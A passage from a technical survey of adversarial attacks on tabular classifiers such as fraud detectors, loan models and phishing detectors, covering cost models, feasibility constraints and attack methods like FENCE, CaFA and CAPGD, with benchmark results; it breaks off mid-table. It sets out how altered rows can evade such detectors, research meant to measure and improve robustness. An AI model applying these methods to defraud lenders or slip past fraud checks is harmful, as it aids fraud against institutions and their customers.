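Utility-bounded training also helped against cost-bounded attackers, but cost-bounded training did little against utility-bounded attackers on HomeCredit, and with a budget of 4,000 it even raised their profits. On IEEE-CIS it did help against them, but training for a budget of $30 reduced accuracy so much that removing the features was the better choice. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso recommend utility-bounded training when the attacker's aim is unknown. That advice assumes the defender can estimate the attacker's gains, which is easier for a payment of known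 size than for a loan. For HomeCredit, they counted the whole loan as the gain, although an applicant who intends to repay gains much less.

### Attackers who want only one kind of error

A fraudster wants the detector to mark fraud as genuine and has no reason to get genuine payments blocked, so Kireev and colleagues run their attacks only from fraud to genuine. For this attacker, the training objective takes the worst case over altered rows only when y is fraud, and uses the ordinary loss L(θ, x, y) when y is genuine. The model then doesn't have to resist changes that nobody would make. According to Kireev and colleagues, this kind of training can give a better balance of accuracy and robustness.

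Robust accuracy can also be misleading when attacks go in only one direction. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 400 of 500 fraudulent payments and 400 of 500 genuine ones. If attackers then disguise every fraudulent payment, the detector catches no fraud, but its robust accuracy is still 40% because it classifies 400 genuine payments correctly. The share of fraud that the detector still catches under attack is more informative.

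### False claims and real changes

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso argue that any valid row that achieves the attacker's goal within the budget is a threat, even if the alteration changes the row's true class. This is reasonable for card fraud, since a stolen card is still stolen whatever device the thief reports. It is less reasonable for loans, where a real change, such as losing a job, can change the correct decision, and training a classifier to ignore that change would make its decisions worse.

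Their prices for loan applications do not separate the two cases. A change of education costs $1,000 whether the applicant forges a diploma or earns one, but only a real education is likely to help with repaying the loan. The important difference is whether the change affects the outcome that the classifier predicts, and even a true new value may not affect it. Under the same price list, an applicant can spend $100 to put someone else's car in their own name and return it after the application. The ownership record is accurate when the lender checks it, but the applicant is no more likely to repay.

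This distinction is central to strategic classification, a field that Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues introduced in 2016. In the usual model, an institution announces a classifier, and each person then chooses the row x̂ that maximises

u · 1[f(x̂) = accept] − c(x, x̂),

where u is the value of being accepted and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. People therefore change their rows only if this turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than u. This is almost the same as a utility-bounded attacker with τ = 0, but the people who respond include qualified applicants. As *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) points out, such changes harm the institution only when the person is truly unqualified. If a qualified applicant changes a row to avoid a mistaken rejection, the decision becomes correct.

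Later work distinguishes manipulating one's features from becoming more qualified. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) sorts this literature into studies of people who manipulate, people who improve, and people who choose between the two. In its model of university admissions, learning test tricks from a tutor and cheating on the test both count as manipulation, because neither affects the student's ability to graduate.

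A classifier can encourage improvement if it relies on features that cause the outcome. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) gives the example of an exam that leads students to study and learn. A lender that rewards paying off other debts gives applicants a reason to become safer borrowers, while one that rewards a certain email domain only encourages them to open a new account. But people can also falsify features that affect the outcome, such as income. The altered row looks the same whether the change is real or falsified, so researchers who keep the original label in an experiment assume that the change was a false claim or had no effect on the outcome.

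### Can a defender know the costs?

Most of the prices above are rough estimates, and they vary between papers. For IEEE-CIS, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso price a change to any new email domain at $0.20, while Kireev and colleagues price it at anything from $0.12 to $50 or rule it out. For income, the first paper sets the cost at $1 for each extra dollar claimed and the second at about $10 for a fake payslip, though they use different datasets. Raising a claimed income from 40,000 to 50,000 therefore costs $10,000 under the first paper's prices and about $10 under the second's. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that prices fluctuate and leave the effects of a wrong cost model to future work.

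Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso reply that a distance budget also requires a judgement about what attackers can do. They add that the defender needs only a lower bound on the costs, since a model that resists attackers who pay $10 for a change also resists attackers with the same budget who pay $20. This second point is correct for security, but a bound that is too low can reduce accuracy.

For example, suppose a bank wants to lend to people who earn at least $50,000, a loan is worth $500 to each applicant, and overstating income costs $50 per $1,000. Applicants can then profitably overstate their income by almost $10,000. If the bank requires a stated income of $60,000, only people who earn more than $50,000 will reach it. But if overstating actually costs $100 per $1,000, applicants who earn between $50,000 and $55,000 cannot profitably reach the requirement, so the bank wrongly rejects them.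 If it costs only $25, people who earn just over $40,000 get loans.

In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) prove that for any two different cost functions of the type they study, there are data on which a linear classifier that is perfect under one gets half of all cases wrong under the other. This is a worst case, but they also find large losses when each class follows a simple bell-shaped distribution. Misjudging the cost of changing a feature does the most damage when that cost is low. With $10 to spend, an attacker can change a feature by 100 units at $0.10 each but only 50 at $0.20, while the same ten-cent error on a price of $5 hardly matters. They propose training against the worst cost function in a set of plausible ones. This method applies to numeric features whose costs follow a norm, so it does not cover cost matrices for categories.

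A wrong cost model can also help the attacker. If a defender assumes that one feature is harder to change than another when the reverse is true, training makes the model rely more on the feature that is actually easier to change. Simulations by Björkegren and colleagues suggest that milder errors are tolerable. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.27 on unaltered data and 3,961 once people responded to it. A regression that anticipated their responses had an error of 1.9 with the true costs, and 10.8 when the assumed costs were double the true ones and ignored links between features. However, doubling every cost doesn't alter which feature is easiest to change, so this did not test the more dangerous mistake of confusing hard-to-change features with easy ones.

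Costs can also be measured, as Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) did in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, using an app that records how people in Kenya use their phones. They paid participants to change particular behaviours, such as sending more texts, and estimated costs from the responses. They then offered rewards to participants whose phone use made the app classify them as, for example, high earners. Telling participants the exact rule reduced performance by 23% for standard rules and by 9.3% for rules trained with the measured costs.

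Guessing the costs worked less reliably. In the appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how people would respond to the payments. Their answers implied a cost for sending extra texts about 100 times the measured one, so a defender could not have used the guesses as a lower bound. For the rule that predicts income, the guessed costs still gave about 80% of the improvement from the measured costs. For the rule that predicts intelligence, they gave none, although even the measured costs helped little. These comparisons are forecasts from the fitted model, and the participants, unlike fraudsters, had nothing to fear from being caught.

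Attackers also differ in how easily they can change their behaviour. In the Kenyan experiment, people who described themselves as skilled with technology found it easier, and much of the remaining variation was unexplained. A single cost matrix has to describe either a typical attacker or the best-equipped one, such as a fraudster who already holds stolen cards of every brand and can switch between them at no extra cost.

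Finally, the classifier can change what it costs to manipulate features. Alhanouti and colleagues give the example of American colleges, which stopped requiring admission tests during the COVID-19 pandemic. As a result, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and spending moved to essay coaching and extracurricular activities. The researchers train a classifier for one year while accounting for a range of manipulation costs that it might lead to in the next. In simulations based partly on admissions data, this classifier did somewhat worse in the first year but had a lower total loss over both years, partly because it made later manipulation more expensive.

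## Which altered rows could exist in the real world?

A cost matrix can forbid a change by giving it an infinite cost, but it cannot make one change require another, because the attacker's total cost is a sum over separate features. An infinite cost on changing the lender's ratio would rule out the impossible case where only the ratio changes, from 0.25 to 0.24, but it would also forbid legitimate changes to income or loan amount that alter the ratio. Feasibility constraints, the rules that every valid row must satisfy, handle such cases.

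### Kinds of constraint

A loan application might have to satisfy these rules:

| Kind | Rule | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed feature | The applicant cannot edit the lender's record of past defaults | Two past defaults become none |
| Range | The loan is between 1,000 and 40,000 | A loan of 55,000 |
| Type | The employment code is 0, 1, 2 or 3 | A code of 1.4 |
| One category at a time | Housing status has exactly one 1 | (0.6, 0.4, 0) |
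| Relation | Ratio = loan amount / income | 10,000, 40,000 and 0.24 |

An attack can enforce all of these except the last by treating each feature separately. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the usual methods, which are to leave fixed features out of the attack (masking) and to clip or round the others to permitted values. Rounding can undo a change that is too small. For example, if the attack has moved housing status only to (0.6, 0.4, 0), rounding returns it to "rents".

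Relations are harder because the correct value of one feature depends on others. In data from Lending Club, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, identified 94 range rules and 10 relations. One relation gives the monthly instalment I for a loan of L at a monthly interest rate R over T months:

I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

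A loan of 10,000 at 1% interest a month, repaid over 36 months, has a monthly instalment of 332. An attack that lowers the loan to 9,000 without changing the rate or term also has to lower the instalment to 299.

### Turning rules into penalties

Simonetto and colleagues write such rules in a small formal language. An expression is a constant, a feature's value in the altered or original row, or a combination of these using addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. A basic rule either compares two expressions or restricts a feature to a list of values, and basic rules can be joined with "and" and "or". Because expressions can include original values, a rule can require that the number of past loans not fall. If-then rules can be written using "or". For example, "if the applicant is a student, the loan is at most 5,000" becomes "the applicant is not a student, or the loan is at most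 5,000".

Each rule then becomes a penalty, which is zero if the row satisfies the rule and grows with the size of the violation:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a is at most b | max(0, a − b) |
| a is less than b | max(0, a − b + τ), where τ is tiny |
| a equals b | \|a − b\| |
| a is one of several values | distance from a to the nearest of them |
| A and B | penalty of A + penalty of B |
| A or B | the smaller of the two penalties |

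If the applicant has 7 open accounts but only 5 accounts in total, the rule "open accounts are at most total accounts" gives a penalty of 2. An attack can try to reduce the sum of all penalties while making the model misclassify the row. C-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent from the same paper, works this way.

The size of a penalty depends on how the rule is written. For the false ratio of 0.24, "ratio = loan / income" gives a penalty of 0.01. Writing the same rule as "loan = ratio × income" gives |10,000 − 9,600| = 400. The second version therefore has far more influence on an attack that minimises the sum. Rescaling the features narrows such gaps but may not remove them.

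### Changing related features together

Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, keep the row valid throughout the attack. They group features that depend on each other into families and choose one representative for each family. The attack then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient and pick the changeable feature with the largest value.
2. If that feature belongs to a family, move the family's representative along its gradient and recalculate the other members.
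3. If the row is now too far from the original, halve the step and try again.
4. Stop when the model is fooled.

For a ratio, FENCE changes the numerator, keeps the denominator fixed and recalculates the ratio. In the loan example, it might lower the loan from 10,000 to 8,000 and set the ratio to 0.20. This update never changes the income, so an attack that falsifies income needs a separate update.

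Chernikova and Oprea tested FENCE on two neural networks. One detected computers infected by a botnet, using 756 traffic statistics, of which the attacker could change 432 by sending extra traffic. FENCE fooled it on 99% of the infected cases at an l2 distance of 16, and in one example needed only 12 extra connections. The other network detected malicious internet domains from 89 features, 31 of them changeable. At a distance of 20, the results on 412 malicious domains were:

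| Attack | Success | Keeps related features consistent |
|---|---|---|
| FENCE | 98.3% | yes |
| FENCE, choosing features at random | 91.7% | yes |
| Carlini and Wagner's image attack | 98% | no |
| The same image attack, with dependent features recalculated afterwards | 2 of 412 | yes |

One row from the image attack had 233.56 connections from a single address, but an average of 59.94 connections per address. Recalculating the dependent features removed such contradictions, but also nearly all of the attack's effect. FENCE often succeeded even with randomly chosen features, which suggests that this classifier was easy to fool as long as the changes were consistent.

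### Repairing rows with a solver

A solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of rules. It can replace FENCE's hand-written updates, but Simonetto and colleagues found that running one after PGD did not work. On the Lending Club data, PGD alone fooled a neural network on 22% of rows, but none of the altered rows were valid. After the solver's repairs, 2% were valid and none fooled the network. On botnet data, PGD alone fooled the network every time but produced no valid rows. The solver made every row valid, but none still fooled the network.

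Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues had more success with a solver in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021), and learned the rules from data instead of writing them by hand. They used an algorithm by Leslie Valiant that starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes every rule that at least one row in the data breaks. Suppose that in a network dataset the service SSH appears only with the protocol TCP, NTP only with UDP, and DNS with both. One surviving rule is "the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP", so SSH requires TCP.

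In their experiments, however, each rule could name only one value per feature. They chose this limit because it gives the most permissive rules and so restricts the attacker least. The limit also prevented the algorithm from learning the SSH rule from these two features, because that rule has to name both DNS and NTP.

If an altered row broke a learned rule, the solver could try to repair it by changing up to a fifth of its features, starting with those whose values satisfied the fewest rules. Sheatsley and colleagues tested this on a network intrusion dataset with 11 features and a phishing dataset with 10. Up to 82% of PGD's rows broke the learned rules, and on the phishing data the solver failed to repair about 40% of them. They also designed an attack that changes one feature per step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its rows broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver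 could repair almost all of them. They attribute the difference to PGD changing many features at once, while the solver may change only a few.

### Mining rules and limiting the repair

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) combines an attack that changes few features with a different kind of learned rule, the denial constraint. Denial constraints come from database research and list conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of rows. For loan applications, one such rule could be that if two applicants have the same loan amount, the one with the higher income cannot also have the higher ratio.

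This rule follows from the formula for the ratio but is weaker. It rejects our applicant's false ratio of 0.24 only if the comparison data include someone who borrowed 10,000 and earns between 40,000 and about 41,667.

CaFA has three stages:

1. **Mining.** An algorithm finds denial constraints that at most 1% of the training data violate, and CaFA keeps the 5,000 that rank highest on measures such as brevity and support in the data. To limit computation, it checks each rule against a single comparison row.
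2. **Attack.** A version of PGD called TabPGD scales each step to the feature's range and lets ordered features move by at most a thirtieth of it, or 6,667 for incomes between 0 and 200,000. It rounds whole-number features. For a categorical feature, it adds up the gradients over all steps so far and picks the category with the largest total. An optional extension reruns the attack, each time freezing the feature that contributes least.
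3. **Repair.** A solver changes as few features as it can, and at most half, until the row satisfies the mined rules.

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the completeness and soundness of the learned rules on Bank Marketing, a dataset of bank clients. Completeness is the share of genuine rows that satisfy all the learned rules. To measure soundness, they altered genuine rows so that each broke one of four hand-picked rules, then counted how many of the altered rows the learned rules rejected.

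| Learned rules | Number | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, set used in CaFA | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

Even the set used in CaFA rejects about one genuine client in eight and accepts a quarter of the deliberately broken rows. The hand-picked rules are also imperfect. One correctly requires that a client whom the bank had not contacted before has no known outcome from earlier contact. Another requires every student to be single and at most 35 years old, which is usually true but not necessary, and 0.2% of the rows break it.

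On phishing, bank and census income data, CaFA produced more rows that both satisfied the mined rules and were misclassified by the model than PGD, C-PGD or MoEvA2 (a genetic search by Simonetto and colleagues) did. This held for both types of neural network tested. Successful attacks changed 15–30% of the features on average.

### Refinement by diffusion

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from data, so it learns what typical rows look like. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues, 2025) uses one to repair rows during an attack. Its method, CARDIFF, alternates between a few steps of PGD and a few steps of denoising. After each denoising step, it moves the row in the direction that most reduces the total violation, the sum of the squared violations of six relations.

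On Lending Club data, the results were:

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Total violation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| CPGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD, an adaptive version of CPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CARDIFF comes much closer to satisfying the rules than the other attacks, but its average violation is not zero. A lender's software that checks whether the ratio equals loan divided by income would reject even a small violation. Dogoulis and colleagues report the size of the violations but not the share of rows that satisfy every rule, so we can't tell how many of these rows a lender would accept. The method also needs rules with a gradient, so a rule such as "housing status has exactly one 1" would need a smooth approximation or a separate repair step.

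### Do constraints make models robust?

Constraints only remove options from an attacker, so they cannot make a model less robust to attacks with the same budget. Researchers disagree about how much they help. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that constrained domains are naturally more robust than images. In their phishing experiment, enforcing the learned rules restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy under PGD.

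However, they counted every row that the solver could not repair as correctly classified. A failed repair shows only that one solver, changing a fifth of the features, found no valid row near one starting point. Another attack might still find a valid row that the model misclassifies.

Ben-Tov and colleagues ran CaFA on the phishing data with rules from Valiant's algorithm in place of denial constraints. CaFA produced valid rows that fooled the model in 87.6% of cases, while Sheatsley and colleagues had reported at most 60.0%. Part of the difference may come from the models, since each group trained its own. But on the same model as CaFA, a reimplementation of the earlier PGD attack reached 32.4%, and PGD with better settings reached 67.1%. Much of the protection that the rules appeared to give was therefore due to weak attacks.

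Experiments by Simonetto and colleagues support this for neural networks but also show that constraints can matter. MoEvA2 starts from copies of the original row and selects for misclassification, small changes and low penalties. It found valid rows that fooled the Lending Club network in 97% of cases, while PGD, which ignored the rules, managed only 22%. Against a random forest that detected malware, MoEvA2 could fool the model on every file and could find valid rows within the distance limit for every file, but it found rows that did both for only 39%. This result comes from one attack, so such rows could exist for more of the files.

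The choice of model may matter as well. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, used CaFA to compare neural networks with kernel machines, which classify a row by its similarity to each training row. They tested a standard kernel machine and a recursive feature machine, which also learns how much weight each feature should have in the similarity. With a limit of 0.03 of each feature's range, accuracy before the attack and after the attack and repair was:

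| Dataset | Neural network | Standard kernel machine | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 94.8% → 38.1% | 92.6% → 36.8% | 95.2% → 56.4% |
| Bank Marketing | 87.8% → 80.8% | 89.7% → 85.6% | 89.7% → 66.2% |
| Adult (census income) | 84.3% → 61.3% | 72.4% → 45.4% | 80.8% → 33.7% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust on the first two datasets and less robust on Adult. But a different kernel machine does best on each of those two datasets, and the other does worse than the neural network, so someone choosing a model in advance could not rely on either.

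Accuracy after the attack is also measured only on rows that satisfied the mined rules, so each model is scored on a different set of rows. This probably explains why accuracy on Bank Marketing was, at some limits, higher on attacked rows that had not been repaired than on unaltered data. About 88% of the clients in that dataset did not buy the product, so a model that always predicts "no" would be about as accurate as these models are before the attack. Yadav and colleagues add that attacks tuned for neural networks may make kernel machines look more robust than they are.

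### Valid but implausible rows

A row can satisfy every rule and still look odd. If the loan applicant claims an income of 200,000 and the ratio falls to 0.05, the row is valid, but a reviewer might wonder why someone with that income has to borrow 10,000. Dyrmishi and colleagues call a row plausible if it looks realistic to an expert. Their example of an implausible row is one where the reported income doesn't fit the applicant's employment status or declared expenses. A row can also look ordinary but be invalid, for example if it lists a ratio of 0.24 when the loan amount and income give 0.25.

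Software can reject an invalid row automatically, but an implausible row fools the system unless a person or an anomaly detector checks it. Rules mined from data do not separate invalid rows from implausible ones, because an algorithm that has only the data cannot distinguish impossible combinations from rare ones. If an evaluation treats the rule about students as a constraint, it will ignore an attacker who claims, truthfully or falsely, to be a 40-year-old student.

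An attack can look for plausible rows by searching the latent space of an autoencoder, a network that compresses each row into a short code and reconstructs the row from it. The attack changes the code and decodes the result, rather than changing income or housing status directly. Codes are continuous even when some features are categorical, and decoded rows tend to resemble the training data. Ben-Tov and colleagues list an earlier black-box attack by Mathov and colleagues that uses a trained encoder to capture relations between features. A decoder only approximates these relations, so a decoded ratio may be close to loan divided by income without being equal to it. Dogoulis and colleagues describe generative methods that reduce such violations by adjusting the code in small steps.

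Repairing an altered row can also make it less plausible. Ben-Tov and colleagues suspect that their solver leaves a statistical trace because it changes more features by smaller amounts, and they suggest that a detector could look for this trace.

### Valid rows that nobody can produce

Written rules can be incomplete, because the people who write them may overlook a relation or not know about a check that the lender keeps secret. Learned rules can also be too strict, excluding rows that could exist. Sheatsley and colleagues found that 1.7% of genuine test rows in the intrusion data broke the rules learned from the training data. One learned rule described how failed connections to a certain service were spread across destinations. It came almost entirely from past probing attacks, and a new attacker need not follow the same pattern.

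Even a complete set of rules for valid rows would not show how to produce the object a row describes. An attacker changes a web page, a program or an application form, and the defender's software turns it into features. In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) call the task of finding an object that produces given features the inverse feature-mapping problem. They argue that attacking rows directly is a practical substitute, because earlier experiments on text, malware and botnets found that constrained attacks on rows could assess robustness with a fraction of the resources needed to alter real objects.

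An applicant can change a feature such as a claimed loan amount by typing a different number. Other features can be much harder to change. In one of FENCE's successful attacks on the domain classifier, the age of the domain's registration rose from 349 to 3,616. If the unit is days, the attacker would have to wait almost nine years. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge this difficulty and note that a user can mark the feature as fixed.

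Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether altered rows could be turned into working pages, using 11 real phishing pages that their model had detected. They ran several attacks on each page's features, then tried to edit the page and its address by hand to match the altered row. At best, this worked for about 55% of the pages, and the edited pages kept their appearance. Attacks that also followed the mined rules did no better than attacks that only limited how many features changed. The rules captured obvious relations, such as the fact that an address cannot contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler ones between the proportions of different kinds of links on a page.

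## Do attacks designed for images work on tables?

Any image attack will run on a table once its columns are numbers. In several of the experiments above, such attacks fooled the classifier but produced few or no valid rows. One cause is that these attacks ignore relations between features. Another is how they treat categories, which is clear when researchers run the attacks unmodified.

### Five image attacks on eleven datasets

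*TabAttackBench* ran five image attacks and a random-noise baseline against four models. The models were logistic regression, a plain neural network, and two networks called TabTransformer and FT-Transformer, which use attention to relate a row's features to each other. Eight of the eleven datasets contain only numeric features. The other three are mixed:

| Dataset | Numeric features | Categorical features | One-hot columns |
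|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6 | 8 | 99 |
| COMPAS | 8 | 8 | 50 |
| Electricity | 7 | 1 | 7 |

The benchmark scales numeric features to lie between 0 and 1. Three of its five attacks, FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM) and PGD, limit the largest change to any column. BIM repeats FGSM in small steps, and PGD here differs from BIM mainly in starting from a random point within that limit. The other two attacks look for a small l2 change. DeepFool approximates the boundary between classes by a flat surface, steps just across it, and repeats until the prediction changes. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises the size of the change plus a term that falls as the model gets closer to an error.

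Besides success rates, TabAttackBench reports four measures of how noticeable the changes are. Lower is less noticeable on all of them:

- **Proximity** is the l2 distance between the original row and the altered one.
- **Sparsity** is the number of changed columns, which the results give as a percentage.
- **Deviation** is the share of altered rows that are outliers, meaning that their Mahalanobis distance exceeds a threshold from the chi-squared distribution.
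- **Sensitivity** is Σᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| / σᵢ, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of column i, so a change counts for more in a column that normally varies little.

FGSM, BIM and PGD had the highest success rates on Adult and COMPAS, but nearly all the rows they produced were outliers. On Adult, only 14% to 34% of the rows from Carlini and Wagner's attack and 20% to 46% of those from DeepFool were outliers. DeepFool gave the best overall balance between success and small changes. The most common budget for FGSM, BIM and PGD was 0.3, which lets every numeric feature change by up to 30% of its range at once. If incomes run from 0 to 200,000, an applicant could misstate income by 60,000.

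The results are harder to interpret because the success rate counts every row that the model gets wrong after the attack, including rows it got wrong before. The plain network classifies 67% of COMPAS rows correctly, so the success rate would be about 33% with no attack. The budgets are also unclear. TabAttackBench describes 0.3 as the common setting for these comparisons, but changing all 105 columns of Adult by 0.3 gives an l2 distance of only 3.07, and the reported distance for PGD on the plain network is 4.42. At least some of the results must therefore come from larger budgets.

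### Did any attack change a category?

Against the neural networks, FGSM and BIM changed most numeric columns but at most about 1% of one-hot columns. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack also changed almost no categories, but PGD changed about half of the one-hot columns on all three mixed datasets. *TabAttackBench* suggests that PGD's projection step helps it move between categories.

An attack that changes half of the columns in these datasets produces rows with values that correspond to no category. Each change of category alters two one-hot columns, so replacing all eight categories in an Adult row would change 16 of the 99 columns, or 16%. The maximum is 32% on COMPAS and 29% on Electricity.

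The random start is a more likely explanation. It adds a small random number to every column, and about half of these numbers are negative. Most one-hot columns contain 0, so if the attack clips values to the range 0 to 1, the negative numbers have no effect and about half of the columns change. BIM has no random start, which would explain why it doesn't change these columns.

FGSM and BIM probably leave the one-hot columns unchanged in the neural networks because the gradient never reaches those columns. This would happen if a network first converts each one-hot group into a category number and then looks up an embedding, because a lookup has no gradient. TabAttackBench instead attributes the unchanged columns to a bias in the attacks towards numeric features. But FGSM moves every column that has a nonzero gradient by the full budget, and on logistic regression the same attacks changed 40%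 to 52% of the one-hot columns.

### Small steps and large steps

Even with a useful gradient, a small perturbation cannot change a category. With an l-infinity budget of 0.3, PGD can move the loan applicant's housing status from (1, 0, 0) to (0.7, 0.3, 0). The network may misclassify this vector, but it rounds back to "rents".

The same happens with any l-infinity budget below 0.5, because the original category keeps a value above 0.5 and every other category stays below it. In l2, the nearest point where another category ties with the original is (0.5, 0.5, 0), at a distance of 0.71. With a smaller l2 budget, rounding always restores the original category.

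Large steps cause a different problem. Silva and colleagues attacked a network intrusion detector built with CatBoost, using 1,000 test rows. The detector used two numeric features (bytes sent and the longest gap between packets) and two categorical ones (protocol and connection state). One attack was HopSkipJump, a decision-based image attack. It starts from a heavily altered input that the model misclassifies, then moves it closer to the original while keeping the prediction wrong.

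Without constraints, HopSkipJump wrote values as high as 247,739 into the one-hot columns for connection state. These columns averaged over 700 each, although in valid data the averages of all the state columns add up to 1. The attack probably applied the same range to every column, including byte counts, which can be very large. The detector did not reject such rows. A decision tree that checks whether a column exceeds 0.5 treats 247,739 the same as 1, so it still processes a row that puts a connection in several states at once.

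Silva and colleagues then repeated the attacks with a correction at the end, which rounds whole-number features and keeps only the highest value in each one-hot group. The share of predictions that changed was:

| Attack | No constraints | Corrected at the end |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| Zeroth Order Optimization | 0% | 0% |

Here, rounding selects the column with the largest number instead of restoring the old category, and about half of HopSkipJump's successes survive. Zeroth Order Optimization estimates a gradient by making tiny changes to the input and observing the model's output. It found nothing, which is expected because a tree ensemble's output rarely responds to tiny changes.

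The evaluation tool also adjusts misclassification rates for unrealistic rows, which lowers HopSkipJump's unconstrained rate from 81.8% to 0.12%. It multiplies the rate by a factor that shrinks as distance grows and is about 0.0014 at HopSkipJump's typical distance. The adjusted rate is therefore not the share of rows that were valid.

A poor choice of attack can make a model look safe. The tool combines its measures into a score from 0 to 100. With the unconstrained attacks, the detector scored 83, or "very robust". With the corrected attacks and A2PM, an attack designed for tables, it scored 65 on average and 13 in the worst case. A2PM changed 89.2% of predictions in under a second. However, the tool does not check relations between features, so some of A2PM's rows may pair a protocol with a state that the protocol cannot have.

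### Building the rules into PGD

Correcting rows only at the end wastes much of the attack's work, so Silva and colleagues propose enforcing validity at every step. Gradient attacks of this kind already exist. The earliest in this line is CPGD, the attack from 2021 that turns each rule into a penalty. It replaces the model's loss with

J(x) = L(θ, x, y) − Σ penalty(x, ω),

where the sum runs over all rules ω. Raising J pushes the row towards an error and towards validity at once. These aims can conflict, and a penalty rarely makes an equality hold exactly. If the attack lowers the loan amount and the ratio in separate steps, the ratio will usually end up slightly wrong.

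Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, developed a stronger version called CAPGD. Each iteration first takes an ordinary gradient step and then mixes it with the previous move:

zₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + ηₖ ∇J(xₖ) )

xₖ₊₁ = R( Π( xₖ + α(zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + (1 − α)(xₖ − xₖ₋₁) ) )

Π brings the row back within the permitted distance, ηₖ is the step size, R is a repair step, and α is 0.75. Suppose the first iteration lowered the loan amount from 10,000 to 9,600, and the next gradient step would lower it to 8,800. That step is a change of −800 and the previous change was −400, so the new amount is 9,600 − 0.75 × 800 − 0.25 × 400 = 8,900. The repair step then sets the ratio to 8,900 / 40,000 = 0.2225.

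CAPGD differs from CPGD in four ways:

- **Adaptive steps.** The step size starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints, CAPGD halves it if J rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint, or if the best value of J has stopped improving.
- **Momentum.** A quarter of the previous move carries over, which smooths the path.
- **Two starting points.** The attack runs once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget, in case the original lies in an area from which it reaches only invalid rows.
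- **Repair.** If a rule says that one feature equals a formula, R recalculates that feature after every iteration. R also enforces ranges, types and fixed features, but not other relations, such as "open accounts are at most total accounts".

CAPGD takes its step-size rule and its value of α from an image attack by Croce and Hein. Much of CAPGD is therefore still an image attack, with the penalties and repair added for tables.

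### Combining gradients with a genetic search

MOEVA (called MoEvA2 above) is a genetic search that needs no gradient. It keeps a population of altered rows and scores each on three objectives: how close the model is to an error, the distance from the original, and the total penalty. Each generation, it combines and mutates rows to create 100 new ones, then keeps the best 200. A row can survive if it does well on one objective but badly on another, so an invalid row that fools the model may later combine with a valid one that does not.

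Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) first runs CAPGD on every row that the model classifies correctly. An altered row counts as a success only if it satisfies all the rules, lies within the budget and causes the model to misclassify it. CAA then runs MOEVA on the original rows for which CAPGD failed.

Simonetto and colleagues tested these attacks on five types of neural network and four datasets (phishing addresses, Lending Club loans, botnet traffic and intensive-care patients). They attacked only rows from the class that matters, such as loans that should be rejected, with an l2 budget of 0.5. The table shows robust accuracy for some of the 20 combinations of network and dataset. RLN, VIME and STG are network types that differ mainly in how they are trained or how they select features.

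| Data and network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% |
| Loans, RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Loans, VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% |
| Loans, STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Patients, TabNet | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
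| Botnet, TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

CAPGD fools the RLN loan model on almost every row, but the model would appear perfectly robust if tested only with CPGD. Across all datasets and networks, CPGD succeeded on 132 original rows and LowProFool on 3. CAPGD succeeded on all of these and on 6,597 others.

CAPGD and MOEVA each succeed on rows where the other fails, so neither can replace the other. CAA runs CAPGD first and then MOEVA, which can save time. On the RLN loan model, CAA took 10 seconds and MOEVA alone took 50. On the botnet data, where CAPGD never succeeds, CAA was slightly slower than MOEVA. *TabularBench* (2024), a public comparison of models and defences, uses CAA as its standard attack.

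### Which parts of CAPGD matter?

Simonetto and colleagues also removed parts of CAPGD one at a time. Without the repair in each iteration, results on the phishing and patient data hardly changed, but on the loan data the attack became weaker against every network:

| Loan model | Full CAPGD | No repair | No adaptive steps |
|---|---|---|---|
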